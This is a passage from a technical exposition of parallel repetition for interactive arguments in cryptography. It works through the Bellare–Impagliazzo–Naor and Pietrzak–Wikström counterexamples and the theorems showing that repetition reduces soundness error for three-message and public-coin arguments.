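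A cheater without the key can pass half the time by encrypting a 0, which wins whenever b is 1. No polynomial-time cheater can do noticeably better. When the cheater sends C, it knows only the public key and B. C can open to only one bit, so if the cheater goes on to win, C must already have been an encryption of 1 − b. If a cheater wins with probability p, we can therefore run it for the first two messages and stop, which turns B into an encryption of the opposite bit with probability at least p. This algorithm is as fast as the cheater, so by the first property of the encryption, p is at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

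With Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the soundness error would be 1. The cheater would multiply B by y to obtain C, and could easily compute the string s that opens C once the verifier revealed r. As in the encrypted-bit test, a prover with unlimited computing power passes every time, whatever the encryption scheme.

### The crossing attack on two copies

When the verifier runs two copies in parallel, it sends ciphertexts B₁ and B₂ of independent random bits b₁ and b₂. The cheater sends each ciphertext back in the other copy, so C₁ = B₂ and C₂ = B₁.

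The verifier then opens B₁ and B₂ by revealing both bits and both random strings. These are also what the cheater needs to open its own ciphertexts. It opens C₁ with the bit and string for B₂, and C₂ with those for B₁. Both openings are valid, so the verifier only has to compare the bits:

| b₁ | b₂ | Bit the cheater opens in copy 1 | Bit the cheater opens in copy 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
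| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It loses both |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | It wins both |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | It wins both |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | It loses both |

The cheater wins both copies whenever the two bits differ, which has probability 1/2. If the errors multiplied, this probability would be about 1/4. No polynomial-time cheater can win both copies with probability noticeably above 1/2, because a cheater facing only one verifier could simulate the second verifier itself and win at least as often. Two copies therefore have the same error as one, up to a negligible amount.

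The attack works without breaking the encryption. The cheater sends the ciphertexts unaltered, without knowing either bit. In a single copy, the only ciphertext it could send back is B, which always loses because it contains b rather than the opposite bit. The second copy gives it a ciphertext of an independent bit, and that copy's verifier opens the ciphertext when the cheater needs it opened.

### Extending the attack to k copies

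For k copies, Bellare and colleagues use a longer protocol, DDk. The verifier again starts by sending an encryption B of a random bit b, but the prover now replies with k − 1 ciphertexts. After the verifier opens B, the prover opens all of its ciphertexts. The verifier accepts if the openings are valid, none of the prover's ciphertexts equals B, and the exclusive-or (XOR) of b and the prover's k − 1 bits is 1, meaning that an odd number of these k bits are 1. For k = 2 this is DD2, because the XOR of two bits is 1 exactly when they differ.

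An honest prover decrypts B and chooses its bits at random from those that make the total XOR equal to 1. A cheater can pass half the time by encrypting arbitrary bits.

DDk needs both properties of the encryption. Suppose k is 3 and a cheater could make a second encryption of b that it could open after the verifier opened B. It would send this ciphertext with an encryption of 1. The two copies of b would cancel in the XOR, leaving 1, so the cheater would always pass. The verifier rejects ciphertexts equal to B because copying B would allow the same attack.

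The two properties concern only one new ciphertext at a time, but a cheater in DDk may combine several. Chosen-ciphertext security, which Pietrzak and Wikström assume, covers this case and implies non-malleability. It requires that no polynomial-time attacker who receives B can guess b correctly noticeably more than half the time, even if a helper decrypts any other ciphertexts.

Suppose a cheater passes one run of DDk with probability p. The attacker gives B to the cheater, receives k − 1 ciphertexts, asks the helper to decrypt them, and guesses that b is the opposite of the XOR of the decrypted values. If one of the ciphertexts equals B, the cheater has already lost, and the attacker guesses at random. The attacker is right whenever the cheater would have passed, so p is at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

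The cheater attacks k parallel copies by sending each verifier the ciphertexts of all the other verifiers. In copy 3, for example, it sends every ciphertext except B₃. Once the verifiers have opened their ciphertexts, it uses their bits and strings to open its own. The total in copy 3 is b₃ XORed with the other bits, which is the XOR of all k bits. Every other copy has the same total. The cheater therefore wins all k copies if the XOR of the k bits is 1, and loses all of them otherwise.

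With three copies, the cheater wins on 001, 010, 100 and 111, four of the eight equally likely combinations. For any k, half of all combinations have an XOR of 1, so the cheater wins all k copies at once with probability 1/2. (This ignores the negligible chance that two verifiers send identical ciphertexts.) With twenty copies of DD20, it succeeds half the time, whereas under the product rule it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

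### Does the attack depend on sharing a public key?

All the copies of DDk use the same public key. If each copy had its own key, a ciphertext from copy 2 would generally be useless in copy 1. One might object that copies with a shared key aren't independent, so we shouldn't expect repetition to work.

Pietrzak and Wikström agree that a shared string can make repetition useless for trivial reasons. They give the example of a verifier that accepts whenever the public string has one particular value. If every copy uses the same string, they all accept or all reject, so running them in sequence doesn't reduce the error either. DD2's error, however, does fall when the verifier runs the copies in sequence.

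They also remove the key by replacing the encryption with a commitment scheme, which lets someone fix a value without revealing it and open it later. Haitner describes a version of this protocol for two copies using locked safes. The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and gives it to the prover, who hands back a safe of its own. The verifier opens its safe, then the prover does the same, and the verifier accepts if the two safes are different but contain the same bit. A cheater who faces two verifiers hands each one the other's safe, and both accept whenever the verifiers' bits are equal.

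The commitments must also be non-malleable. In particular, nobody should be able to take a commitment to a random bit and produce other commitments whose contents XOR to that bit noticeably more than half the time. Pietrzak and Wikström cite constructions of such commitments, some of which need stronger assumptions than usual.

Without a secret key, an honest prover can't see the verifier's bit and passes only half the time. Pietrzak and Wikström solve this by letting the prover choose between the commitment test and a sound protocol for whatever claim it wants to prove. The verifier sends the first messages of both at once, so the choice doesn't require another message. An honest prover always chooses the sound protocol and passes. A cheater chooses the commitment test, where it can pass all the copies half the time, for any number of copies up to k. This extends the attack to ordinary arguments,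 whose provers have no special key.

### Why the attack needs four messages and hidden coins

The crossing attack depends on the order of the four messages. The verifier first sends a ciphertext, which the cheater can forward. The cheater must then commit before the verifier reveals anything. The verifier's second message contains the openings, which the cheater uses in its final message. In a three-message protocol that starts and ends with the prover, the prover commits before the verifier has sent anything, so it has nothing to forward.

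The number of messages also affects whether a cheater for many copies can be turned into a cheater for one. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner explain in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles* that once the first message of a three-message protocol is fixed, the other two amount to a puzzle and a proposed solution. Whoever created the puzzle can check the solution. A cheater for one copy can therefore create k − 1 puzzles, add the real one, and ask the k-copy cheater to solve them all. It repeats this with new puzzles of its own until the solutions to all k − 1 are correct, then sends the real verifier the solution to the real puzzle.

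This method fails for DD2. The single-copy cheater receives B₁ from the real verifier and creates B₂ itself. Following the two-copy cheater's strategy, it must send B₂ to the real verifier and B₁ to the simulated one. Before sending B₂, it needs to know whether the simulated copy will accept, so that it can start again with a new B₂ if not. That depends on whether B₁ contains the opposite of b₂, and the single-copy cheater can't decrypt B₁. It finds out only when the real verifier opens B₁, after it has sent B₂. In the terms of Canetti and colleagues, the puzzle's creator can no longer check a solution without further communication.

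The verifier must also hide its coins. If it sent b openly in the first message, a cheater could encrypt the opposite bit and pass every time. One copy would then have error 1, and repetition could not reduce it. Pietrzak and Wikström note that every counterexample of this kind must use private coins, because others have proved that parallel repetition works for public-coin arguments. According to *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, the early results left open which private-coin protocols with more messages benefit from parallel repetition, and how quickly their error falls.

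In the crossing attack, the prover deceives an honest verifier. The attack does not depend on whether the protocol is zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Pietrzak and Wikström point out that parallel repetition can also destroy this property, in which case a dishonest verifier may learn the prover's secrets.

### Why running the copies in sequence stops the attack

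In sequential repetition, copy 1 ends before the verifier creates B₂, so the cheater has no other ciphertext to forward in copy 1. In copy 2, it can send B₁ and open it correctly, but b₁ is independent of b₂, so it wins only half the time, whatever happened in copy 1.

Pietrzak and Wikström prove for a closely related protocol that the chance of winning k sequential copies is at most (1/2)^k plus a negligible amount. The same argument works for DD2. If a cheater did noticeably better, it would win some copy noticeably more than half the time after winning all the earlier ones. An attacker trying to break the encryption could play the verifier in those earlier copies, give up if the cheater lost any of them, and otherwise send the ciphertext it wanted to break as the verifier's first message in the next copy. This works because the attacker knows the results of the earlier copies before it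 uses the ciphertext. In parallel repetition, it would have to use the ciphertext before it knew the other results.

In *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP* (1997), Damgård and Pfitzmann noted that no general theorem on sequential repetition of arguments seemed to have appeared in the literature. They proved that m independent sequential runs reduce a constant error of e to e^m, provided that the definition of soundness covers cheaters with advice, a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the length of the input.

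The proof uses a tree of all possible conversations, with each branch cut off where the verifier rejects. If a cheater passes all m runs with probability above e^m, the tree must contain a point between runs from which the cheater passes the next run with probability above e. A cheater for a single run could start from this point, but finding it might take too long, so the advice supplies the m-run cheater's state at that point.

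Damgård and Pfitzmann also show that the error can't keep falling exponentially if all the runs depend on a single instance of a hard problem, such as one public key. A cheater who breaks the key wins every run. This is why the bound for sequential copies with a shared key includes a negligible term that doesn't shrink as the verifier adds copies.

### The same protocol with two provers

Pietrzak and Wikström observe that the protocols of Bellare and colleagues can be restated with two provers and only one question and answer each. For DD2, the verifier can send B to the first prover and the opening of B to the second. The first prover replies with C, and the second with an opening of C.

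If both provers run in polynomial time, the soundness error of one copy is still at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount, because a single prover in DD2 could imitate both by running the first prover's strategy on B and then the second's on the opening. When two copies run in parallel, the first prover swaps the ciphertexts and the second swaps the openings, and they win both copies whenever b₁ and b₂ differ. As in Feige's agreement game, both wins depend on a single comparison between two independent bits.

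The comparison with two-prover games also suggests a possible limit to the counterexamples. In general, the decay in Raz's theorem depends on the length of the provers' answers, and the prover's messages in DDk grow in proportion to k. The attack on DDk keeps its success probability constant only up to k copies. If there are fewer than k, the cheater fills the empty places with encryptions of 0, and the attack still works. If there are more, the cheater can attack them in groups of k, but must succeed in every group. Against twenty copies of DD2, this strategy succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about once in a thousand attempts. That is far more often than the product rule predicts, but the probability still falls as the verifier adds copies. Pietrzak and Wikström point out that the DDk protocols therefore leave open whether parallel repetition might always work when the length of the messages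 doesn't depend on the number of copies.

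## One protocol that defeats any number of repetitions, and verifiers with shared secrets

With the DDk protocols, making parallel repetition fail for more copies requires longer messages. This leaves open the possibility that repeating any fixed argument enough times eventually reduces its soundness error, even if slowly, as it does for two-prover games.

Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed a limit on how anyone could prove this. Pietrzak and Wikström later constructed a single argument whose soundness error stays above a fixed level when any polynomial number of copies run in parallel.

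### A limit on black-box proofs

Bellare and colleagues proposed a second four-message protocol, LC, whose messages have a fixed length however many copies the verifier runs. It uses numbers modulo 3 instead of bits, and its soundness error is 1/3. They proved that no black-box reduction can show that parallel repetition reduces this error at all.

A black-box reduction turns a cheater for k copies into a cheater for one copy. The reduction can send the k-copy cheater messages, read its replies and restart it, but can't use knowledge of how the cheater computes its replies. It must therefore work for every successful cheater, including one that gets help from an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step.

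The proof gives the cheater an oracle that lets it win any polynomial number of copies of LC together about as often as it can win a single copy. The oracle doesn't raise the cheater's chance of winning a single copy noticeably above 1/3. A black-box reduction showing that the error falls would turn this cheater into one that wins a single copy noticeably more than a third of the time, which is impossible.

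The theorem leaves open whether repetition reduces the error of LC. No known program does what the oracle does, so the proof doesn't provide an efficient cheater who could win many copies in practice. Pietrzak and Wikström point out that parallel repetition might still reduce the error of every argument, but that proving this might require details of how the cheater works. Some proofs in this field already use such details to a small extent. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* covers cheaters with quantum computers, and its proof for public-coin protocols depends on how much memory the cheater has. The proof sends the cheater more dummy questions than that memory can hold, so the cheater can't keep track of the real one.

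### Letting the prover choose the length

Pietrzak and Wikström settled the question for protocols with eight messages by changing DDk in two ways.

They first let the prover choose k during the protocol. An honest prover needs only one ciphertext, but a cheater who faces 1,000 copies can choose k = 1,000 and use 999 ciphertexts in each. This makes a single protocol open to attack for every number of copies. However, the prover's messages can now be longer than any fixed polynomial, so a polynomial-time verifier can't always read them.

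The second change shortens these messages. The prover sends a hash of the list of ciphertexts, a short string computed from the whole list, instead of the list itself. The hash function is collision-free, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find two lists with the same hash, so the prover is committed to one list even though the verifier never sees it.

The prover must still convince the verifier that the hidden list meets the rules. It does this with a universal argument, a tool Barak and Goldreich introduced for showing that the prover knows a hidden input that a given program accepts within t steps. The verifier's work depends on the length of the public statement, not the length of the hidden input. The statement includes t in binary, so a limit of a million steps takes only 20 digits.

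Universal arguments also let an efficient algorithm recover the hidden input bit by bit, by repeatedly running a prover who passes often enough. The verifier doesn't do this during the protocol, but the proof of soundness depends on it.

The new protocol replaces bits with the numbers from 0 to 16, added modulo 17. In the version with a public key, it works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a random number b from 0 to 16. It sends an encryption B of this number, together with a hash function.
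2. The prover sends k and the hash of a list of ciphertexts. It then gives a universal argument that it knows a list with this hash and that B is not on the list.
3. The verifier opens B by revealing b and the random string that it used.
4. The prover sends the hash of a list of openings. It gives a second universal argument that it knows openings with this hash, that they open the ciphertexts on the first list, and that b and the opened numbers add up to a multiple of 17.

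The verifier accepts if both universal arguments convince it. Each argument takes four messages, but the parties can send parts of different steps together, so the whole protocol takes eight. An honest prover decrypts B, encrypts the one number that makes the sum a multiple of 17, and passes except with negligible probability.

The verifier also rejects if k or either time limit t is too large. This cutoff has to grow faster than every polynomial in the security parameter n, because otherwise enough copies would defeat the attack. Pietrzak and Wikström suggest n^(log n). For n = 1,024 this is 2¹⁰⁰, which the verifier can still read because it is only 101 binary digits long.

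To cheat in k parallel copies, the cheater uses the same attack as against DDk, and in each copy it puts the other verifiers' ciphertexts on its list. The cheater knows the list and later learns its openings, so it can give both universal arguments honestly. It wins every copy if the verifiers' k numbers add up to a multiple of 17, which happens with probability 1/17, and otherwise it wins none.

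### An error that stays above 1/17

The main theorem of Pietrzak and Wikström states that there is an eight-message interactive argument with the following properties, under assumptions described below:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim.
- In a single run, the soundness error is at most 3/4.
- For any polynomial number of parallel copies, the soundness error is at least 1/17, up to a negligible amount.

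The attack succeeds about 5.9% of the time against 49 copies, and at the same rate against 49 million. If errors multiplied, 49 copies would reduce an error of 3/4 to less than one in a million.

For repeated runs, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error. A cheater can pass a single run with probability 1/17 by encrypting a guess, so the error of one run is between 1/17 and 3/4. If it is 1/17, repetition has no effect, and if it is higher, repetition might reduce it, but never below 1/17. For DDk, by contrast, we know that the error is 1/2 for both one copy and k copies, up to a negligible amount.

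Later papers sometimes describe the result more strongly. According to *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021), it rules out the possibility that enough repetitions will improve the soundness of an argument. The theorem does allow the error to fall from 3/4 to 1/17, but no polynomial number of copies can reduce it to 1%.

The gap between the two figures comes from the proof that a single run is sound. As with DDk, the proof turns a successful cheater into an attacker on the encryption, who gets the cheater's ciphertexts decrypted and works out the verifier's number from the results.

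In DDk, the attacker could read the ciphertexts directly. Here it has to extract them from the first universal argument, which doesn't always work. The extracted list also has to be the one the cheater would open later, which the proof checks using a hypothetical second extraction. If the cheater passes with probability δ, the first extraction succeeds with probability close to δ/2 and the second, given the first, with probability close to δ/4. When both succeed, the two lists must match, because otherwise the cheater would have found two lists with the same hash.

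The attacker therefore guesses correctly with probability close to δ²/8 or higher. For δ = 3/4 this is about 7%, while secure encryption should limit any attacker to about 1/17, or 5.9%. This contradiction shows that no efficient cheater passes with probability 3/4. The protocol uses 17 values instead of bits because an attacker can guess a bit correctly half the time, so a success rate of 7% would not contradict the encryption's security.

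Sequential repetition does reduce the error. Damgård and Pfitzmann's general theorem implies that k sequential runs of the version without a public key have error at most (3/4)^k. Pietrzak and Wikström state a stronger bound for the version with a public key, (1/2)^k plus a negligible amount, but omit the proof. For k = 1 this would improve on the bound of 3/4 that they do prove, so (3/4)^k is the safer figure.

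### What the eight-message argument assumes

The theorem requires a family of collision-free hash functions and a commitment scheme in which the sender sends a single message. As in the keyless version of DDk, the commitments must be non-malleable with respect to XOR. Pietrzak and Wikström mention a construction by Pass and Wee that requires only a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) that resists attackers for almost exponential time.

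The hash functions and commitments must both resist attackers who run for somewhat longer than polynomial time, because k can be larger than any polynomial. A polynomial-time cheater might refer to a list far longer than it could write out, and the attacker in the proof would need more than polynomial time to extract that list.

In their 2007 conference paper, Pietrzak and Wikström had all copies use the same public key and the same hash function. The protocol therefore wasn't an interactive argument in the usual sense, where the parties begin with nothing in common except the claim. In the journal version, they have the verifier choose the hash function itself, and they remove the public key the same way they do for DDk.

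### A four-message protocol in a generic group

The extra messages come from the universal arguments. Pietrzak and Wikström also describe a protocol with only four messages, in which the cheater can compress its long list by adding up its entries. They analyse this protocol in an idealised setting called a generic group.

We can think of this group as the numbers from 0 to p − 1, added modulo a large prime p that only the honest prover knows. An oracle gives every number a random label. Anyone can ask for the label of a number, and anyone who has two labels can ask for the label of the sum. But going from the label of x to the label of −x is hard without p. A prover who knows p can use repeated doubling and adding to get the label of (p − 1)x, which equals −x modulo p, in few steps. A public rule also marks about half of all labels.

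1. The verifier chooses a random number x and sends its label.
2. The prover chooses a number y whose label is marked, and sends the label of y − x.
3. The verifier reveals x.
4. The prover reveals y.

The verifier accepts if the label of y is marked and the label of y − x is the one that the prover sent.

A cheater that doesn't know p can produce only labels of numbers of the form a + bx, where it knows a and b. After sending one, it has to reveal a + (b + 1)x as its y. When it sends the label, x is still almost completely random from its point of view, so y is too, and the label of y is marked only half the time. The cheater could avoid this by making b + 1 a multiple of p, which would cancel x, but its chance of finding such a multiple is negligible. The soundness error is therefore 1/2, up to a negligible amount.

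Suppose a cheater faces three copies in which the verifiers have chosen 17, 40 and 65. It sees only the labels, but it can add them. In each copy it sends the label of the sum of the other two numbers:

| Copy | Verifier's number | Number whose label the cheater sends | Number the cheater reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 40 + 65 = 105 | 122 |
| 2 | 40 | 17 + 65 = 82 | 122 |
| 3 | 65 | 17 + 40 = 57 | 122 |

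After the verifiers reveal their numbers, the cheater answers 122 in every copy. The subtraction is right each time (for example, 122 − 17 = 105). Whether the verifiers accept depends only on whether the label of 122 is marked, so the cheater wins all three copies or loses all three. The same attack wins any polynomial number of copies with probability 1/2, up to a negligible difference. The cheater still sends only one label per copy, because even a sum of a thousand numbers has one label.

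Pietrzak and Wikström regard this as stronger evidence than the oracle for LC, which they call "quite sophisticated". The generic group is much closer to something that might exist. If someone found a real group with the same properties, the protocol could become a genuine four-message counterexample, but the two knew of no suitable group. Some familiar groups fail because finding an element's inverse is easy even without knowing the group's size. In the group used in RSA encryption, for example, Euclid's algorithm does this quickly.

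### The gap between four and seven messages

A counterexample needs at least four messages, because parallel repetition reduces the error of every three-message argument. For any number of copies fixed in advance, we can build a four-message protocol that defeats that many repetitions. The only protocol proven to defeat every polynomial number of copies has eight messages. In 2012, Pietrzak and Wikström described it as an open question whether four to seven messages are enough.

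In *An efficient quantum parallel repetition theorem and applications*, Bostanci, Qian and colleagues (2023) still cite the black-box barrier at four messages and the eight-message protocol as the strongest negative results for classical protocols. They conjecture that parallel repetition also fails for four-message protocols when the cheater has a quantum computer, but leave a proof to future work.

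Bostanci and colleagues do prove a quantum counterpart of the result for DDk, in which each protocol is designed for a particular k. The proof assumes commitments that remain non-malleable against quantum attackers who see and make many commitments at once. If committing and opening together take c messages, for every k there is a 2c-message protocol whose soundness error doesn't fall when k copies run in parallel. A four-message protocol would need commitments that take one message to make and one to open. At the time, nobody had constructed such commitments that were secure against quantum attackers, although Bostanci and colleagues considered their existence plausible.

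The gap appears to remain open. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, write that no general theorem can cover private-coin arguments, but the only evidence they cite is the four-message protocols from 1997, which must be designed for a given k.

### When every copy holds the same secret

In all these protocols, the verifier hides only its random coins, which are fresh for each copy. A cheater facing one verifier can therefore imitate the others, so winning k copies can't be noticeably easier than winning one. If the verifier also uses the same secret in every copy, the cheater can't imitate the other verifiers, and repetition can increase the error.

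Bellare and colleagues give an example based on factoring, which Pietrzak and Wikström recount. Everyone knows a large number N, but only the verifier knows its two prime factors. The verifier flips a coin and, if it lands heads, tells the prover the factors. Whether it lands heads or tails, the verifier then accepts if the prover can name them. Assuming N is too hard to factor, a cheater passes one copy half the time.

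In k parallel copies, the cheater needs only one coin to land heads. It can then give the primes in every copy, so it fails only if all the coins land tails. The error rises to 1 − 2^(−k), which is 75% for two copies and 99.9% for ten. Running the copies in sequence avoids this increase, but the error stays at 1/2. The cheater has to get through the first copy before it sees the second coin, and it passes that copy half the time. If it does, it knows the primes and passes every other copy.

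An even simpler verifier uses the same secret bit in every copy and accepts if the prover guesses it. A cheating prover can send the same guess in every copy, so the soundness error is 1/2 for any number of copies, whether they run in parallel or in sequence.

These examples may seem unfair to parallel repetition, because sequential repetition fails too. One could still hope that parallel repetition works for every protocol where sequential repetition does. Pietrzak and Wikström refute this with a protocol they number Protocol 1, in which the verifier and the honest prover both hold the secret key of an encryption scheme:

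1. The verifier encrypts a random bit b and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The prover encrypts a random bit of its own and sends the ciphertext C.
3. The verifier decrypts C and sends back the result, unless C is the same as B, in which case it refuses.
4. The prover names b, and the verifier accepts if it is right.

An honest prover decrypts B and passes. A cheater without the key can have one ciphertext other than B decrypted. Chosen-ciphertext security guarantees that this doesn't help it find b, so it guesses b correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

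When the copies run in parallel, the cheater sends each verifier the ciphertext from the next copy, and sends the last verifier the ciphertext from the first. Each verifier refuses to decrypt only its own ciphertext, so it decrypts the one it receives. The cheater learns every bit and passes all the copies, unless two neighbouring verifiers sent the same ciphertext. Running just two copies raises the soundness error from 1/2 to almost 1.

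This trick fails when the copies run in sequence. During copy 1, the ciphertext for copy 2 does not exist yet. During copy 2, the cheater can get the ciphertext from copy 1 decrypted, but it has already had to answer copy 1. Pietrzak and Wikström prove that the soundness error of k sequential copies is at most (1/2)^k plus a negligible amount.

The table leaves out negligible amounts and includes DD2, where the verifier has no lasting secret:

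| Protocol | Secret used in every copy | Error of one copy | Error of ten copies in sequence | Error of ten copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring test | The two primes | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Secret-bit test | The bit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Protocol 1 | The secret key | 50% | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| DD2 | None | 50% | 0.1% | at least 3.1% |

The last figure is for a cheater who attacks DD2 in five pairs.

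### When every copy uses the same random parameter

The copies can also share public information, such as a random string that everyone receives at the start. As we saw, no kind of repetition helps a verifier that accepts whenever this string has one particular value. Such a verifier doesn't have to exchange messages with the prover, so the cheater may have no messages to carry from one copy to another.

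A less extreme protocol might have error 1 for a tenth of all strings and error 1/2 for the rest, so one run has an average error of 55%. Ten sequential runs with fresh coins but the same string would reduce the error to almost zero for the strings with error 1/2 and leave it at 1 for the others. The average would fall to just above 10%, and more runs could not bring it below 10%.

To separate this problem from the effect of running copies in parallel, Pietrzak and Wikström suggest stating theorems for a fixed parameter. Such a theorem bounds the soundness error of k copies that all use the same string in terms of the error of a single run with that string. It is useful if a single run has an error well below 1 for most strings. Public keys normally meet this condition because almost every key is hard to break. Håstad and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for public-coin protocols.

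## Arguments for which parallel repetition works

Parallel repetition reduces soundness error in arguments with at most three messages and in public-coin arguments of any length. In both cases, a cheating prover for one copy can simulate the other copies and sample how the rest of the interaction might go. If it goes badly, the prover can back up and try other messages in the simulated copies.

The single-copy cheater runs the k-copy cheater as a program on its own computer, so it can save the program's state and restart it from there as often as needed. It can't restart the real verifier, who asks each question only once.

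### The three-message theorem

In a three-message protocol, the verifier sends only one message, the challenge, so once the single-copy cheater receives it, there are no later verifier messages to predict. The cheater still can't tell whether the real verifier will accept, because that may depend on the verifier's hidden coins.

In their 1997 proof, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor have the single-copy cheater guess this verdict from the simulated copies:

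1. It starts the k-copy cheater, which produces a first message for every copy. It picks one copy at random and sends that copy's message to the real verifier.
2. It places the real challenge in the chosen copy. For the other copies, it makes up challenges by running the verifier's program with coins that it knows.
3. It collects the k answers and counts how many of the simulated copies reject. Call this number t.
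4. With probability 2^(−t), it trusts the answer in the chosen copy and sends it to the real verifier. Otherwise it restarts the k-copy cheater from the point after the first messages, keeps the real challenge, makes up new challenges for the other copies and tries again.

*Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* recounts an example, due to Chung, in which a single-copy cheater does badly by sending an answer only when every simulated copy accepts. Suppose a cheater for twenty copies passes all of them once in a thousand attempts and otherwise fails exactly one copy, chosen at random. When the nineteen simulated copies all accept, the real copy is usually the one that fails, so the single-copy cheater would pass only about 2% of the time.

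Under the 2^(−t) rule, the real copy passes about 90% of the time. Attempts in which a simulated copy fails are nineteen times as common as attempts in which the real copy fails. The rule keeps half of the attempts in which a simulated copy fails and all of those in which the real copy fails, so the real copy passes in more than nine kept attempts for every one in which it fails.

The theorem states that if one run has soundness error at most 1 − δ, then k parallel runs have error at most

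(32/δ) · e^(−δ²k/128),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. For a single-run error of 1/2, this is 64 · e^(−k/512). The bound is above 1 until k reaches 2,130, so up to that point it says nothing. It falls to one in a million at 9,203 copies, compared with 20 under the product rule.

The formula also stops applying when the error becomes too small. If the k-copy cheater passes every copy with probability p, the single-copy cheater may have to run it about 1/p times to get one success. This takes polynomial time only if p is at least one over some polynomial in the security parameter n. The proof can therefore rule out a cheater that succeeds once in n⁵ attempts, but not one that succeeds once in 2ⁿ. It establishes an exponential fall in the error only down to a negligible level.

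### Puzzles that only their maker can check

A better bound is possible for two-message arguments, in which the verifier sends a puzzle and the prover returns a solution. Yao showed in 1982 that solving many puzzles together is harder than solving one if anyone can check a solution. For example, the puzzle might be the output of a function that is hard to reverse, and a solution would be any input that produces it. Canetti and colleagues extended the result to weakly verifiable puzzles, which only the party that made them can check efficiently. In a CAPTCHA, for instance, the program that distorts the letters has the right answer, but a program that tries to read them may be unable to check its answer.

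Their single-copy cheater waits until all the other puzzles are solved, but only after it has searched for harmful correlations between the copies and removed them. Suppose no efficient cheater solves one puzzle with probability above s, yet some cheater solves k puzzles together with probability above s^k. The single-copy cheater generates various first puzzles and estimates, for each, how often the k-copy cheater solves the remaining k − 1. If the rate for some first puzzle is above s^(k−1), it fixes that puzzle and ignores the answer to it from then on. This gives it a cheater for k − 1 puzzles that still beats the product rule, and it repeats the search on those.

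If the k-copy cheater solves the other k−1 puzzles with probability at most s^(k−1), whatever the first puzzle is, but solves all k with probability above s^k, then when it solves the others, it must also solve the first with average probability above s. A single-copy cheater can therefore put the real puzzle first and wait until the k-copy cheater solves all the others. It then succeeds with probability above s, which contradicts the assumption. The estimates introduce small errors, which the full proof has to control.

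In Chung's example, with s = 1/2, the search never reaches the waiting stage. The k-copy cheater solves the last nineteen puzzles about 5% of the time, far above 1/2¹⁹, so the single-copy cheater fixes the first puzzle. It keeps fixing puzzles until one remains, which the k-copy cheater solves 95% of the time. Håstad and colleagues say the resulting bound approaches the one Yao obtained for puzzles that anyone can check.

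### Public coins and any number of rounds

A public-coin verifier is easy to simulate, even over many rounds. The difficulty is choosing good messages for the simulated copies quickly enough.

In Pass and Venkitasubramaniam's proof, the single-copy cheater estimates its chance of winning after each candidate message, assuming it continues with the same strategy. Each estimate therefore requires more estimates in the next round, which require more in the round after. If each estimate took a thousand samples, ten rounds would take about 1,000¹⁰ samples, so their theorem covers only protocols with a constant number of rounds. Bellare and colleagues had asked in 1997 whether repetition also works when the number of rounds grows with the security parameter.

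Håstad and colleagues proved that parallel repetition reduces soundness error in public-coin arguments with any polynomial number of rounds. When the real verifier's message arrives, their single-copy cheating prover draws random messages for the other k − 1 copies. It then simulates the rest of the conversation once, choosing random coins for every verifier, including the real one. If all k copies accept, it keeps the messages it drew for the current round and sends the real verifier the matching reply. If any copy rejects, it draws again. The prover therefore uses the first winning continuation it finds and doesn't search for the best message.

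The expected number of attempts in each round of this search is at most 1/p, where p is the k-copy cheater's overall chance of winning. If the k-copy cheater's chance of winning from some point in the conversation is a, finding a win from there takes 1/a attempts on average, which is very long when a is small. But someone who always follows winning conversations reaches that point with probability proportional to a, so the two factors cancel.

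If the real verifier also chose its messages by searching for wins, the result would be a random winning conversation, and the verifier would accept with certainty. But the real verifier tosses fair coins. Håstad and colleagues bound the difference using the lemma behind Raz's theorem on two-prover games. By this lemma, conditioning on an event of probability p changes the distribution of a randomly chosen copy's message by at most √(log₂(1/p)/k) on average. Because the single-copy cheater chose the real verifier's position at random, the real verifier's coins are distributed almost like coins from a winning conversation.

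The differences add up over the rounds. If the verifier sends m messages and the parallel cheater succeeds against k copies with probability p, the single-copy cheater passes with probability at least about 1 − m√(log₂(1/p)/k). For fixed p, this approaches 1 as k grows. If the single-run error is below 1, p must therefore fall as k grows.

### Reaching the product rule

The proof loses information twice. The lemma converts relative entropy into statistical distance, which introduces the square root, and the proof then adds the distances over the rounds. Håstad and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of rounds by returning to relative entropy. Chung and Liu then reached the best possible rate for public-coin arguments without a Raz-type lemma. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) credits Chung and Pass with a tight bound based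 directly on relative entropy (KL-divergence).

To keep the calculation short, we ignore the limits on sampling. Suppose a cheater passes all k copies with probability p. As in the proof of Raz's lemma, the relative entropy between winning conversations and ordinary ones is log₂(1/p). Because the copies are independent, a random copy contributes at most log₂(1/p)/k of this on average, over all the rounds together.

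The real verifier always accepts in a winning conversation. If it accepts the single-copy cheater with probability q, the relative entropy between winning conversations and the cheater's actual conversations must be at least log₂(1/q). The average relative entropy per copy is at most log₂(1/p)/k, where p is the probability that the parallel cheater wins all k copies, so q ≥ p^(1/k). If no efficient cheater passes one copy with probability above s, then p can't exceed s^k, which is the product rule.

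The two calculations give very different guarantees for a single run. The table compares them for a k-copy cheater that passes all the copies once in a thousand attempts, leaving out the small loss from stopping searches that take too long.

| Copies | Messages from the verifier | Guarantee from statistical distance | Guarantee from relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 20 | 10 | None | 71% |
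| 2,000 | 1 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 29% | 99.7% |

With 20 copies and a single-run error of 1/2, only the last column produces a contradiction.

### What the cheater has to simulate

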